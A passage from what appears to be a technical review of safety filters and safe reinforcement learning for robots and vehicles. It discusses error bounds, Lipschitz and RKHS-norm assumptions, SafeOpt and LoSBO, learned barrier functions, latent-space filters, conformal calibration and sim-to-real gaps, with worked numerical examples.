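Zhao and colleagues tested the full procedure on a simulated arm that had two one-metre links and moved at random near a wall one metre from its base. The state consisted of two joint angles and two joint speeds, with each speed between −0.1 and 0.1 radians per second. They assumed the Lipschitz constants were known and chose β for 99% confidence. The procedure started from τ = 0.5 and ended with a grid step of 0.174, which gave 2,516 transitions and k = 2.54.

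Throughout 2,000 one-millisecond steps, U stayed above the true φ, as it should. With k = 2.54, there was a safe action for each of the 100 combinations of joint speeds sampled at each arm position. With an arbitrary choice of k = 0.1, many states had no safe action.

The evidence for the theorem itself is weaker, because the reported grid does not seem to meet the theorem's own condition. As printed, that condition is

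√τ ≤ Δ / [2(L_d + L_ḋ)(1 + L_f + E)],

where L_d and L_ḋ are the Lipschitz constants of d and ḋ, and E covers the model's uncertainty. L_d is about 1, since turning a one-metre link by a small angle can move its tip by the same number of metres. L_f is at least 1, since the angles hardly change in a millisecond. Even with E = 0 and L_ḋ = 0, a grid step of 0.174 would then require Δ to be at least 1.6 m/s. But the speed limits keep the tip of the arm below 0.2 m/s, so no action could change ḋ by that much.

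A finer grid may not help, because E grows with the number of grid points, and halving τ in four dimensions multiplies that number by 16. The true uncertainty shrinks as data become denser, but this bound on it grows. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) derives a bound that shrinks towards zero, which UAISSA uses in its second experiment but not for the arm.

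### Safety Gym without the guarantee

Zhao and colleagues switched to a deep Gaussian process for Safety Gym, because an ordinary Gaussian process becomes slow with large datasets. The deep version is an approximation based on a neural network, and they acknowledge that using it loses the theoretical guarantee because the error bound does not apply to it. They also replaced the grid with the first million transitions of an ordinary PPO agent, which took about 2.5 hours to run.

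The filtered agent had about 1% of plain PPO's violations. On a goal task with small hazards, for example, its cost rate was 0.97% of PPO's and its return was 94% of PPO's. A safety layer that also learned the dynamics, but assumed linear costs and used no error bars, had 103% of plain PPO's cost rate.

That is a large improvement over a learned model without an error bound. However, the PPO agent that collected the data had no filter, and the 1% does not appear to include its violations. Someone who uses the method to train on a real robot would incur those violations too.

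### 99% of what?

UAISSA's main theorem promises that if φ is at most 0 now, it will be at most 0 at the next step with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 1%, this is a promise about one step. If the steps were independent, the probability of getting through 1,000 of them would be

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. In practice the steps are not independent, because a model that is wrong in one state is often wrong in similar states too. But a per-step guarantee says nothing about how the failures overlap. After 100 steps it cannot even exclude certain failure, since each step might fail in a different 1% of cases.

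A uniform guarantee, the kind that Berkenkamp and colleagues require in their Assumption 2, avoids this problem. With probability 99%, the error bars hold for all states and actions at once, and every step is then safe, however long the system runs. The probability that the error bars fail anywhere, so that the system may be unsafe, is 1% in total. The guarantee holds as long as the system does not change.

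The main text of UAISSA states its calibration condition separately for each state and action, which is weaker than a condition that covers all inputs at once. The bound in its appendix does cover all inputs at once, so the method could have a stronger guarantee than its theorem gives, 99% for the whole run, if the other assumptions hold. The appendix also adds a small constant to the error bars, which U leaves out. The constant can be made negligible, but a strict proof would need to include it.

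Unlike UAISSA, which fits its model only once, Berkenkamp and colleagues refit theirs as new data arrive, so they also need the error bars to remain valid after every refit.

Uniform error bars have to be wider. UAISSA takes its bound from Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*. They bound the error at all points of a fine grid together, then use Lipschitz continuity to cover the points in between. In their formula, the number of standard deviations is

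√(2 ln(M/δ)),

where M is the number of grid points. For a normal distribution, 99% confidence at a single input takes about 2.6 standard deviations. For one input variable between 0 and 1 and a grid step of 0.001, the formula gives 4.8. For six input variables, as many as the arm has if its two actions are included, it gives 9.6. The width grows slowly because M appears inside a logarithm.

### A random function or a bounded norm

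The bound of Lederer and colleagues assumes that the unknown function is a random sample from the prior, the Gaussian process that the user chooses before seeing any data. UAISSA's appendix leaves out this assumption when it restates the theorem. The prior gives some functions higher probability, for example slowly varying ones.

UAISSA's dynamics are deterministic and its data are noise-free, so the only randomness is in which true function is drawn from the prior. The 99% guarantee therefore means that if the dynamics of many robots were drawn from the prior, the error bars would hold for at least 99% of them. It does not give the probability that they hold for one particular robot whose dynamics the prior describes badly. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* gives a way to set the prior's parameters from existing knowledge and stresses that the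 error bounds depend on choosing them well.

The other common way to obtain β treats the true function as fixed but limits how sharply it can vary. A Gaussian process uses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that specifies how similar the outputs at two inputs should be. Each kernel has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different inputs, together with the limits of such sums. Every function f in this space has a norm, written ‖f‖, which is large if f takes large values or changes a lot between inputs whose outputs should be similar under the kernel.

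For example, suppose the kernel gives two nearby inputs a correlation of 0.9. A function that equals 1 at both inputs has a norm of at least 1.03. A function that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second has a norm of at least 4.47, although its values are no larger.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a version of the resulting bound that a computer can evaluate:

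β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

Here R describes the size of the measurement noise, λ is the noise level assumed in the model, and K contains the kernel's value for each pair of recorded inputs. The second term depends on the data and can be computed, but the first is a property of the unknown function, and β can never be smaller than that first term.

In the earlier braking example, the model predicted a deceleration of 5.0 ± 0.2 m/s² on dry roads, and the vehicle had to keep 10.4 m from the wall at 10 m/s. Suppose those error bars were two standard deviations wide. If the norm of the true function is 10, β must be at least 10, so the error bars widen to at least 1.0 m/s² and the distance grows to at least 12.5 m. On gravel, the error would grow from 1.5 to at least 7.5 m/s², and the model could no longer guarantee that braking slows the vehicle.

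Users rarely know the norm. Fiedler and colleagues review many mathematical descriptions of it and find none that turns realistic knowledge about a system into a numerical upper bound. An engineer may know a motor's top speed or a spring's stiffness, but neither gives the norm of the dynamics under a particular kernel. The standard calculations from sampled values give only lower bounds on the norm, just as sampled slopes do for a Lipschitz constant.

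### What happens when the error bars are guessed

Fiedler and colleagues studied the consequences for SafeOpt, a popular method for tuning a machine without trying unsafe settings. SafeOpt runs the machine with one setting, measures its performance, and uses a Gaussian process to predict which other settings will keep performance above a threshold h. It doesn't filter individual actions, but its safety depends on the same kind of error bars.

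As far as the researchers know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the valid β with a convenient constant, usually 2, 3 or 4, which voids the theoretical guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues did the same in their pendulum experiment, as did Cheng and colleagues in RL-CBF.

To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10 and fitted a Gaussian process to 10,000 random datasets for each. With β = 2, the true function went outside the error bars somewhere in 27% of cases on average. The datasets covered only a quarter of the range over which they checked the error bars, which made the test harder, but a uniform guarantee has to hold over the whole range.

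They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The table also includes LoSBO, their own alternative. A performance of 100% means the method found the best setting.

| Method | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that could not start exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
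| SafeOpt, norm set too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

A user with one machine cannot tell in advance whether it resembles the average function or the worst, so the average for β = 2 is a poor guide to that user's risk. Setting the norm very high is safe but often leaves the method unable to try anything new. Even with the correct norm, the method never tried anything new in nearly a third of runs.

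A correct norm is not enough if the kernel is wrong. In another test, the researchers set the length scale four times too long, so the model assumed that the function varied much more slowly than it did. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but only 943 in 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The worst function's rate can't be lower than the average, so one of these figures must be wrong. Either would be far above the 1% that the method was set to allow.

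### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. It needs a Lipschitz constant L for the performance function and an upper limit E on the measurement noise. After measuring a performance y at a setting x, it accepts any other setting x′ for which

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h.

Suppose performance must stay above 5, a trial gives 8, the noise is at most E = 0.5, and performance changes by at most L = 10 per unit of the setting. The true performance at the tested setting is then at least 7.5, so every setting within 0.25 units is safe. This holds with certainty if L and E are correct. The method still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad choice can only waste a trial.

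The user can therefore choose β freely, and the kernel no longer affects safety. In exchange, Fiedler and colleagues give up SafeOpt's proof that the search will eventually find the best setting it can safely reach, although LoSBO performed best in their tests. Requiring bounded noise is also restrictive, because many models assume normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit.

The method still depends on L. In the tests, the researchers calculated L from the artificial function itself and added 10%, which nobody can do for an unknown machine. They reject estimating it from trials, because those trials would already have to be safe. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. An engineer can judge a slope limit like L much more easily than an RKHS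 norm. Both sources are reasonable, but a user who takes L from a simulation again assumes that the simulation is accurate.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep the norm but try to estimate it. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates many random functions that pass close to the measured points and calculates the norm of each. Its estimate is the average of these norms plus a margin to allow for the limited number of functions. The user has to assume that the true norm is no larger than the average norm over infinitely many such functions. If that holds, the estimate exceeds the true norm with high probability.

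In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) base their next method on the largest norms instead of the average. The method computes the norms of 1,000 random functions, discards some of the largest, and uses the largest that remains as its estimate. With the paper's settings, it can discard nearly 80. A neural network also predicts the norm and can raise the estimate further, but the proof does not rely on it. With 99% confidence, the estimate exceeds the true norm with probability at least 90%. Combined with error bars that hold with 99% probability, this gives an 89% probability that all trials are safe.

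In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for two, or 1%, when up to 10% was allowed. The method also tuned two parameters of a controller for a real pendulum over 30 rounds without an unsafe trial. Using separate norms for small regions around the data helps because performance often changes most sharply where a system becomes unstable, so a norm for the whole range may be large because of settings that the method will never try.

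The proof assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions come from the same probability distribution. The 200 test functions nearly satisfied this because the researchers built them, like the random functions, from weighted copies of the kernel, but a real machine may not satisfy it. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption imposes a prior on the true function. As in the work of Lederer and colleagues, the guarantee then holds for functions typical of a distribution the user chose. The data now influence the estimate, which is better than a guess, but they can't show that the chosen distribution is right.

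Tokmak and colleagues also object to LoSBO because estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. This objection is fair when both must be estimated from data, but less convincing when an engineer has a physical reason to assume a slope limit, since there is no comparable way to get the norm.

### Learning the dynamics from a safe start

UAISSA also needs data from dangerous states, and none of these norm estimates removes that need. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) addresses this by starting with at least one control plan that the user knows to be safe and expanding outwards. Its method is for systems in which random disturbances such as wind make each run different, so it learns the probability distribution of the state at each time instead of a single next state.

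In each round, the method runs one plan several times and estimates how likely the system is to be in the safe region at a given time and how likely the run is to end where the user can reset the system. A kernel model extends both estimates to similar plans, with error bars. The method then picks the plan with the most uncertain estimates, among those that meet the required probabilities even at the low end of the error bars. It therefore never has to sample the whole state space, and its proof covers safety during data collection.

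The user must supply the first safe plan and a way to reset, and the dynamics must be smooth enough. The width of the error bars again depends on upper limits for RKHS norms, here those of the safety and reset probabilities as functions of the plan and time. Brogat-Motte and colleagues consider these limits a reasonable minimum of prior knowledge and suggest a cautious overestimate when they are unknown. But in the SafeOpt results, a norm set at twice its true value stopped most runs from exploring at all.

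The guarantee is also limited because it applies to each moment separately. Suppose a plan produces ten equally likely paths, and each leaves the safe region briefly at a different time. At every moment, at least nine of the ten are inside, so the plan counts as 90% safe, but no path stays inside throughout. State-wise safety would require the limit to hold jointly over the whole path.

In the test, a simulated vehicle moved in two dimensions, with strong disturbances in one part of the area. Stricter safety thresholds kept the runs closer to the known plan, so the model learned little about most other plans. When the method required 90% safety, the mean squared error of its predicted safety probabilities across the whole range of plans was 0.70, compared with 0.002 when it explored without restrictions. An error of 0.70 is very large for values between 0 and 1, and probably reflects safe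 plans that the model, with no data nearby, predicts are almost certain to fail.

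## What is left when the model's error has no bound?

Many methods learn from recorded data but put no bound on the error of what they have learned, so they cannot prove that a real system will stay within its limit at every step. Some can work from camera images or handle objects that nobody can describe with equations, and several have had few or no violations in tests.

### A linear guess about the next cost

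Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, describe a safety layer that doesn't predict the whole next state. It predicts only a safety signal c, such as a temperature or a measure of how close a wall is, which must stay below a limit C:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a.

Here s′ is the next state and g(s) is a list of slopes, one for each part of the action, which a small neural network computes from the state. The signal may depend on the state in a complicated way, but it must change in proportion to the action. This makes the nearest acceptable action easy to calculate:

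λ = max{0, (c(s) + g(s)·a − C) / (g(s)·g(s))}, corrected action = a − λg(s).

Suppose the cost is 0.9, the limit is 1, the slope is 0.2 and the agent proposes an action of 1. The predicted next cost is 1.1, so λ = 0.1/0.04 = 2.5 and the corrected action is 1 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which brings the predicted cost down to the limit. But if the true slope is 0.4, the next cost is 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1, which is over the limit. The layer doesn't account for error in the slope, so it makes the same correction whether the slope is well supported or a wild guess.

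The formula also assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time. With several walls, the layer corrects only for the one with the largest λ.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which an agent steered a ball or a spaceship inside walls. They first fitted the slopes to 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and these episodes could end in a violation. After that, the agent with the layer broke no limits in any of ten training runs on any task. Agents that received only a penalty for approaching the walls often broke the limits. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach its target.

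These tasks suited the method. The agent set the ball's velocity directly, so the ball's next position was almost a linear function of the action. The layer also had room for error because it began to correct the ball 0.1 units from the walls of a region one unit wide.

In these tests, when the researchers held one random action throughout each episode, the fitted model became more accurate but the layer less safe. Low average prediction error is therefore generally weak evidence of safety, because the data may leave out actions that the filter has to evaluate.

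In the Safety Gym tests of ISSA, the layer was a baseline and did much worse than ISSA. Across the eight tasks, Zhao and colleagues measured its episode cost at 0.685 to 1.084 times that of unprotected PPO, and it exceeded PPO's on three tasks. They blame the strongly nonlinear dynamics and the use of the raw cost, which does not guarantee that a safe action exists. The raw cost in these tasks is also zero until the robot enters a hazard or touches a pillar. If the layer learned directly from that cost, it had no signal that the robot was approaching an obstacle, whereas the distances that Dalal and colleagues used change well before contact.

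### An exact answer about an inexact model

A neural network can represent nonlinear dynamics, but using one makes it hard to find the best safe action. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wei and Liu, 2021) solves this problem exactly with a method called MIND, which applies to networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise.

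MIND describes each unit with linear inequalities and a switch δ that is either 0 or 1. If z can range from −2 to 3, the output y must satisfy

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z + 2(1 − δ), y ≤ 3δ.

With δ = 1, these inequalities force y = z, and with δ = 0 they force y = 0. This turns the whole network into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and standard software can find its true optimum. In tracking tests without a safety limit, MIND's average error was below 10⁻⁸, while picking the best of 100,000 random actions gave an error of 0.012 and took longer. MIND took 0.36 to 1.24 seconds per step, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of units.

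A second procedure chooses parameters for a safety index with the same general form as ISSA's. It tries many parameter values and keeps those for which every sampled state has a safe action. The proof uses Lipschitz constants to extend this result to the states between samples. These constants are easier to bound here because the network's weights are known. In 100 collision-avoidance tasks, a safe action was always available under the resulting index, and there were no collisions. With a hand-tuned index, there was no safe action at some point in 11 tasks.

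Wei and Liu ran all these tests on the network itself to avoid model mismatch. They warn that an action safe for the network may be unsafe for the real system. If a network learned the vehicle's braking before the pads wore down, MIND would calculate actions as if the pads had not worn. *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (2024) designs the index for the worst next state that a cautious approximation of the network allows. This covers the error in approximating the network, but not the network's own error in modeling the real system.

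### Learning a barrier function from real transitions

*SABLAS* (Qin, Sun and Fan, 2022) uses transitions from the controlled system to correct for this error. It trains two neural networks together, a policy and a barrier function h, and penalizes every sampled transition that breaks the barrier condition. Calculating the penalty requires only the recorded next state. But improving the policy also requires knowing how the next state would have changed with a different action, and a black-box system does not provide this information.

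SABLAS takes only this missing information from a fitted model. It evaluates h at

s̄ = s_model + (s_real − s_model),

and treats the bracket as a constant when it calculates slopes. The model's prediction cancels out, so s̄ equals the real next state. Suppose the model predicts that the vehicle will be 9.5 m from the wall, but it is really at 9.4 m. Training then evaluates h at 9.4 m and uses the model only to judge whether more braking would help. A bad model can push the policy in the wrong direction, but it cannot hide a violation of the barrier condition in a recorded transition.

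In simulation, SABLAS steered a drone among 1,024 others and a ship among 32 others. It scored close to 100% for safety with about a tenth of the samples that three constrained learning algorithms used. The score is the percentage by which the method reduces time in danger, compared with a controller that ignores safety. If that controller is in danger 10% of the time, a method that scores 99% is still in danger 0.1% of the time, or about one second in every 17 minutes.

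Qin and colleagues acknowledge that SABLAS's barrier conditions may fail in states outside the training samples, even when the training penalty is zero. SABLAS also collects its data with the policy it is training, which starts with random weights, so it offers no protection early in training.

### Estimating danger directly

A method can also learn how dangerous each action is without modelling the dynamics. A safety critic is a function Q(s, a), usually a neural network, that estimates the future cost or the chance of a violation after action a in state s. It can account for violations much further in the future than the linear layer can. For the vehicle 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, a good critic would give every action a high estimate, because a crash is already unavoidable.

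In their survey, Zhao and colleagues describe several methods that respond differently when the critic rates an action as too dangerous:

- Recovery RL hands control to a separate recovery policy. It trains this policy and the critic on existing data before the agent starts to learn.
- Conservative Safety Critics draws new actions from the agent's policy until the critic's estimate is below a threshold. It trains the critic to overestimate danger.
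- The Unrolling Safety Layer changes the action in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate fastest, until the estimate reaches the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance of a crash, and the critic estimates 5% for an action whose true chance is 20%. All these methods would allow the action. Overestimating danger makes such mistakes rarer, but it does not limit their size for actions unlike those in the data. The critic also has to learn from failures, which the agent must cause itself unless someone has already recorded them.

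According to the survey, the Unrolling Safety Layer reached zero violations after training on several difficult benchmarks, although a formal guarantee would need a perfect critic. The survey goes too far when it calls violations "inevitable" with Recovery RL on the grounds that nobody can guarantee that its critic is correct. A critic without a proof may still be right in every state the agent visits.

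### Penalties without a filter

Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimization (CPO) assume the least about the dynamics. They are meant to train a policy that avoids violations without a filter.

A Lagrangian method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ while the cost exceeds its limit. Suppose a shortcut earns 5 extra points and causes a collision once in 100 attempts, at a cost of 1. The penalty discourages the shortcut only if λ is above 500, and the agent sees few collisions to learn from. CPO keeps each new policy close to the last one and bounds how far the total cost can exceed the limit on average over runs, but not in any single run.

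The table compares these methods with the linear layer in the ISSA tests. Each entry is the range across the eight tasks, scaled so that unprotected PPO equals 1.

| Method | Episode cost at the end | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear safety layer | 0.685–1.084 | 0.610–1.212 |
| CPO | 0.231–1.052 | 0.221–0.944 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.105–1.587 | 0.159–0.859 |

On seven of the eight tasks, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian ended with a lower episode cost than the linear layer. In these tests, using a poor model of the dynamics was usually worse than using none. Zhao and colleagues also describe AutoCost, which automatically searches for a better cost function to train on. Its agents had no violations after training, but this result is also experimental and has no proof.

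### Safety filters that work from images

Some failures are easy to see but almost impossible to write as equations. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter that stops a robot arm from spilling sweets when it lifts an open bag. The filter uses a world model that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how each action will change the latent.

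A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, is negative when the latent z shows a failure. The filter then applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability inside the world model, by solving

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next latent. A negative V means that failure is unavoidable according to the model. One of the latents had 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so the researchers approximated V with reinforcement learning.

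The filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with the unfiltered policy, which had learned by imitation. Its monitor had an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms. On the real arm, the filter also corrected a person's remote-control commands. None of the methods with proofs described so far could have been used for this task, because they need a state that someone can define and measure. But as Nakamura and colleagues explain, even an exact solution would only assure safety in the robot's "representation of the world".

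That representation can be badly wrong outside the training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a car that never entered one of two forbidden areas. For actions that would take the car into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will allow those actions.

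One method trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure, which the filter must avoid just as it avoids visible failures. The filter therefore steers the system back towards familiar situations before its predictions become unreliable. This works only if the networks disagree where their predictions are wrong, which is not guaranteed.

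Other work makes these filters more flexible. With *AnySafe* (2025), for example, a user can specify a new failure while the robot is running, by supplying an image of it.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can limit a filter's error rate without assuming anything about f. It requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this.

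Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calibrated a filter that gives each action a danger score. They took one hazardous action from each of 598 recorded episodes and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. The filter refuses any action that scores at or above the threshold. If a new hazard is exchangeable with the 598, it is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is 11/599, or about 1.8%. This holds even if the scoring function is poor, although the filter will then usually refuse more safe actions.

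They tested three such filters in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid walls and a block that was visible only in the camera image. One filter used the world model's latent, another used a world model also trained on safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They set all three to miss at most 2% of hazards.

| Filter | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
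|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own latent | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target within sampling error, but the filter based on the world model's own latent missed 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Its encoder had discarded information about the block, so the filter made the same decision whether or not the block was in the way. The guarantee is an average over all hazards, so a low miss rate for walls can offset a high one for blocks. The separate encoder kept the information about the block, and its filter let the planner reach as many goals as it did with no filter.

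Like UAISSA's guarantee, this one applies to each action separately, so the chance of a miss can add up over a run.

Which error the user calibrates also matters. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) limits the chance that a filter accepts a sequence of actions that causes a spill. Seo and colleagues instead calibrate their disagreement threshold on familiar data, because they have no labelled examples of unfamiliar situations. This limits how often the filter rejects a familiar situation, but not how often it accepts an unfamiliar one. They calibrate on whole trajectories because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other and are not exchangeable.

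### When a new policy changes the data

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and the policy determines which states and actions occur. Suppose a model predicts a car's position to within 0.2 m on straight roads but is always off by more than that in corners. If 5% of the calibration data come from corners, an error bar of 0.2 m holds 95% of the time. If a new policy takes the same car, with the same model, on a route where 40% of the data come from corners, the error bar holds only 60% of the time.

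Training can make this worse. If the filter wrongly accepts some dangerous actions that earn a high reward, the agent will learn to choose them more often. The maze experiment already had such a mismatch, because Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions but tested with a planner. With the separate encoder, about 7% of the planner's episodes still ended in a collision, down from 48% without a filter. Mootz and colleagues leave a guarantee for the planner's own actions to future work.

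*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a further "chicken-and-egg" problem that arises when a robot moves among people. The robot needs a safety distance that covers the errors in its predictions of a pedestrian's path. But if it changes its policy to keep that distance, the pedestrian may also walk differently, which changes the errors and therefore the distance the robot needs.

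Researchers have proposed several fixes. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) lists weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration data that resemble the new situation. In the example, data from corners would count for more, but the user has to know how much more common corners have become. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) calibrates separately in different regions of the state space and adds a margin for changes within each region.

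Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold during operation when errors become too frequent or too rare. It does not need exchangeability, but it controls only the long-run average error rate. An error rate of 2% over 1,000 steps allows 20 errors in a row, which could be enough to hit a wall. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that adaptive methods generally give no probabilistic guarantee for control. It instead bounds the largest change in the data that a policy update can cause, and widens the safety margin to cover it. This bound requires a limit on how strongly the system responds to a new policy, so the method again needs an assumption much like a Lipschitz constant.

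*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy whose risk the user already accepts and calibrates how far a new policy may depart from it, based on how likely each policy is to choose an action. With a threshold of 2, the new policy could choose any action at most about twice as often as the old one. The change in action probabilities is the only part of the change that is known exactly, because a program can calculate its own action probabilities. The method still requires the situations the agent faces to come from the same source as before.

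The most direct remedy is to finish training, fix the policy and its filter, and test them together on new runs. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) draws starting states from the conditions of actual use and counts the runs that enter an unsafe state. If 300 runs produce no failure, the user can be 95% confident that at least 99% of future runs will be safe. This guarantee covers whole runs instead of single steps, and it needs no model. But showing with the same confidence that fewer than one run in 10,000 will fail takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the user must repeat the test whenever the policy changes.

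## How does a gap between model and system become unsafe, and can it be measured?

Test runs show how often a system fails, but not why. If a filter's logic is sound and a safe action always exists, a failure usually begins when the real system reaches a different next state from the one the model predicted. A proof can still hold if the user knows the maximum size of this difference and the system has enough margin to allow for it.

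### From a prediction error to a margin

UAISSA adds a margin for model error to its prediction of the safety index φ, and any filter can do the same. If the predicted next state is always within ε of the true one, the filter must accept only actions whose predicted φ is at most −L_φ·ε, where L_φ is the Lipschitz constant of φ.

Take ISSA's index for a robot and one obstacle, with n = 1 and k = 0.5 seconds:

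φ = σ + d_min − d − 0.5ḋ.

Suppose that after one step the model may be wrong by 1 cm about the distance d and by 4 cm/s about its rate of change ḋ. In the worst case, both errors make the robot look safer than it is, and the predicted φ is too low by 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.03, so the filter needs a margin of 0.03. The general formula gives a margin of 0.05 because it multiplies the sum of the two errors by the steeper of the two slopes, which is 1. A designer who knows the error in each variable separately can therefore use a smaller margin.

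The margin helps only if a safe action still exists. Suppose the robot is heading straight for the obstacle at 1 m/s, exactly on the boundary φ = 0, with brakes of 2 m/s² and a control step of 0.1 seconds. Full braking shortens the distance by 9 cm and raises ḋ by 0.2 m/s, so φ falls by 0.01. The margin requires a fall of 0.03, so the filter rejects every action. Raising k makes φ fall further under braking, but it also magnifies the speed error and so increases the margin. At k = 0.625, both the fall in φ and the margin are 0.035, so full braking is just enough.

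If the robot instead acts every 0.01 seconds and the errors per step stay the same, no k is large enough, because full braking changes the speed by only 2 cm/s per step while the model may be wrong by 4 cm/s. An error bound therefore means little without the step length.

### Forecasts over many steps

A filter that predicts one step and then measures the state again starts each prediction without the previous error. Filters that simulate a backup policy have to rely on a longer forecast. Each simulated step adds an error of up to ε, and the dynamics may also enlarge the errors already present. If one step multiplies an existing error by at most L, the error after T steps is at most

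ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

With L = 1.1 and T = 20, this is about 57ε, so an error of 1 mm per step can grow to 5.7 cm. Knoedler and colleagues used a horizon of 100 steps to keep a cereal box upright. Over that horizon, the same L gives about 138,000ε, so an error of 1 mm per step can grow to 138 m, which no margin can cover.

The result depends heavily on L. With L = 1, the error over 100 steps is at most 100ε, and with L = 0.9 it never exceeds 10ε. Feedback can lower L, because a controller that keeps correcting deviations shrinks old errors before new ones are added. The planner of Knuth and colleagues uses feedback this way to follow long plans with a learned model.

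The formula describes the worst case. Random errors partly cancel out, but errors from a wrong parameter add up because they push in the same direction at every step. A vehicle whose brakes are 1 m/s² weaker than the model assumes is 5 mm ahead of the forecast after 0.1 seconds of full braking and 2 m ahead after 2 seconds.

### What simulators leave out

Physics engines approximate friction and contact. Many models omit delays in sensing and computing, and few include wear. Models also need rules for how people and other machines move, and modelers have to guess these rules.

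These gaps can make a policy less safe without reducing its task performance. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, points out that a policy may still place objects accurately on a real robot while exceeding its force limits. It may also avoid collisions but have less room to recover than it had in simulation. A high success rate after transfer is therefore weak evidence that the safety assumptions still hold.

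The twin in *TAIL-Safe* leaves out contact and friction on purpose. *TAIL-Safe* uses it to collect failures without damaging anything, in about 500 runs per task, about 40% of which failed. It then uses these runs to train a function Q(s, a) that estimates the robot's worst future score for seeing the object, recognizing it and being in a good position to grasp it. When Q is negative, the filter changes the action in the direction that raises Q.

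On a real arm, the filter raised the success rate from 20–25% to 100% in two picking tasks, with 50 trials per condition. The unfiltered figures are approximate, since 25% of 50 trials is not a whole number. The tests moved objects by up to 5 cm and turned them by up to 30°, the range the twin had covered. The predictions became unreliable outside that range.

Contact caused errors even within the twin's scope. In 8% of the grasp failures on the real robot, the twin had predicted success, which is the dangerous kind of error. *TAIL-Safe* limits the Lipschitz constant of Q to 2.5, so a small error in the image can shift the score only slightly. But this limit cannot correct training data in which a grasp that would slip counts as a success.

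A filter also needs the current state, and an error in it shifts φ just as a prediction error does. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a robot hand turned objects to target positions. Policies that directly received the object's position and orientation dropped it on 0.7–2.3% of goals on the real robot and 3.7–9.1% in simulation, where the test conditions were harder. The simulated dynamics therefore seem to have been adequate. Estimates from a depth camera transferred much less well. For a wineglass, the estimated orientation was wrong by more than 45° in 21% of steps on the real robot but 0.1% in simulation.

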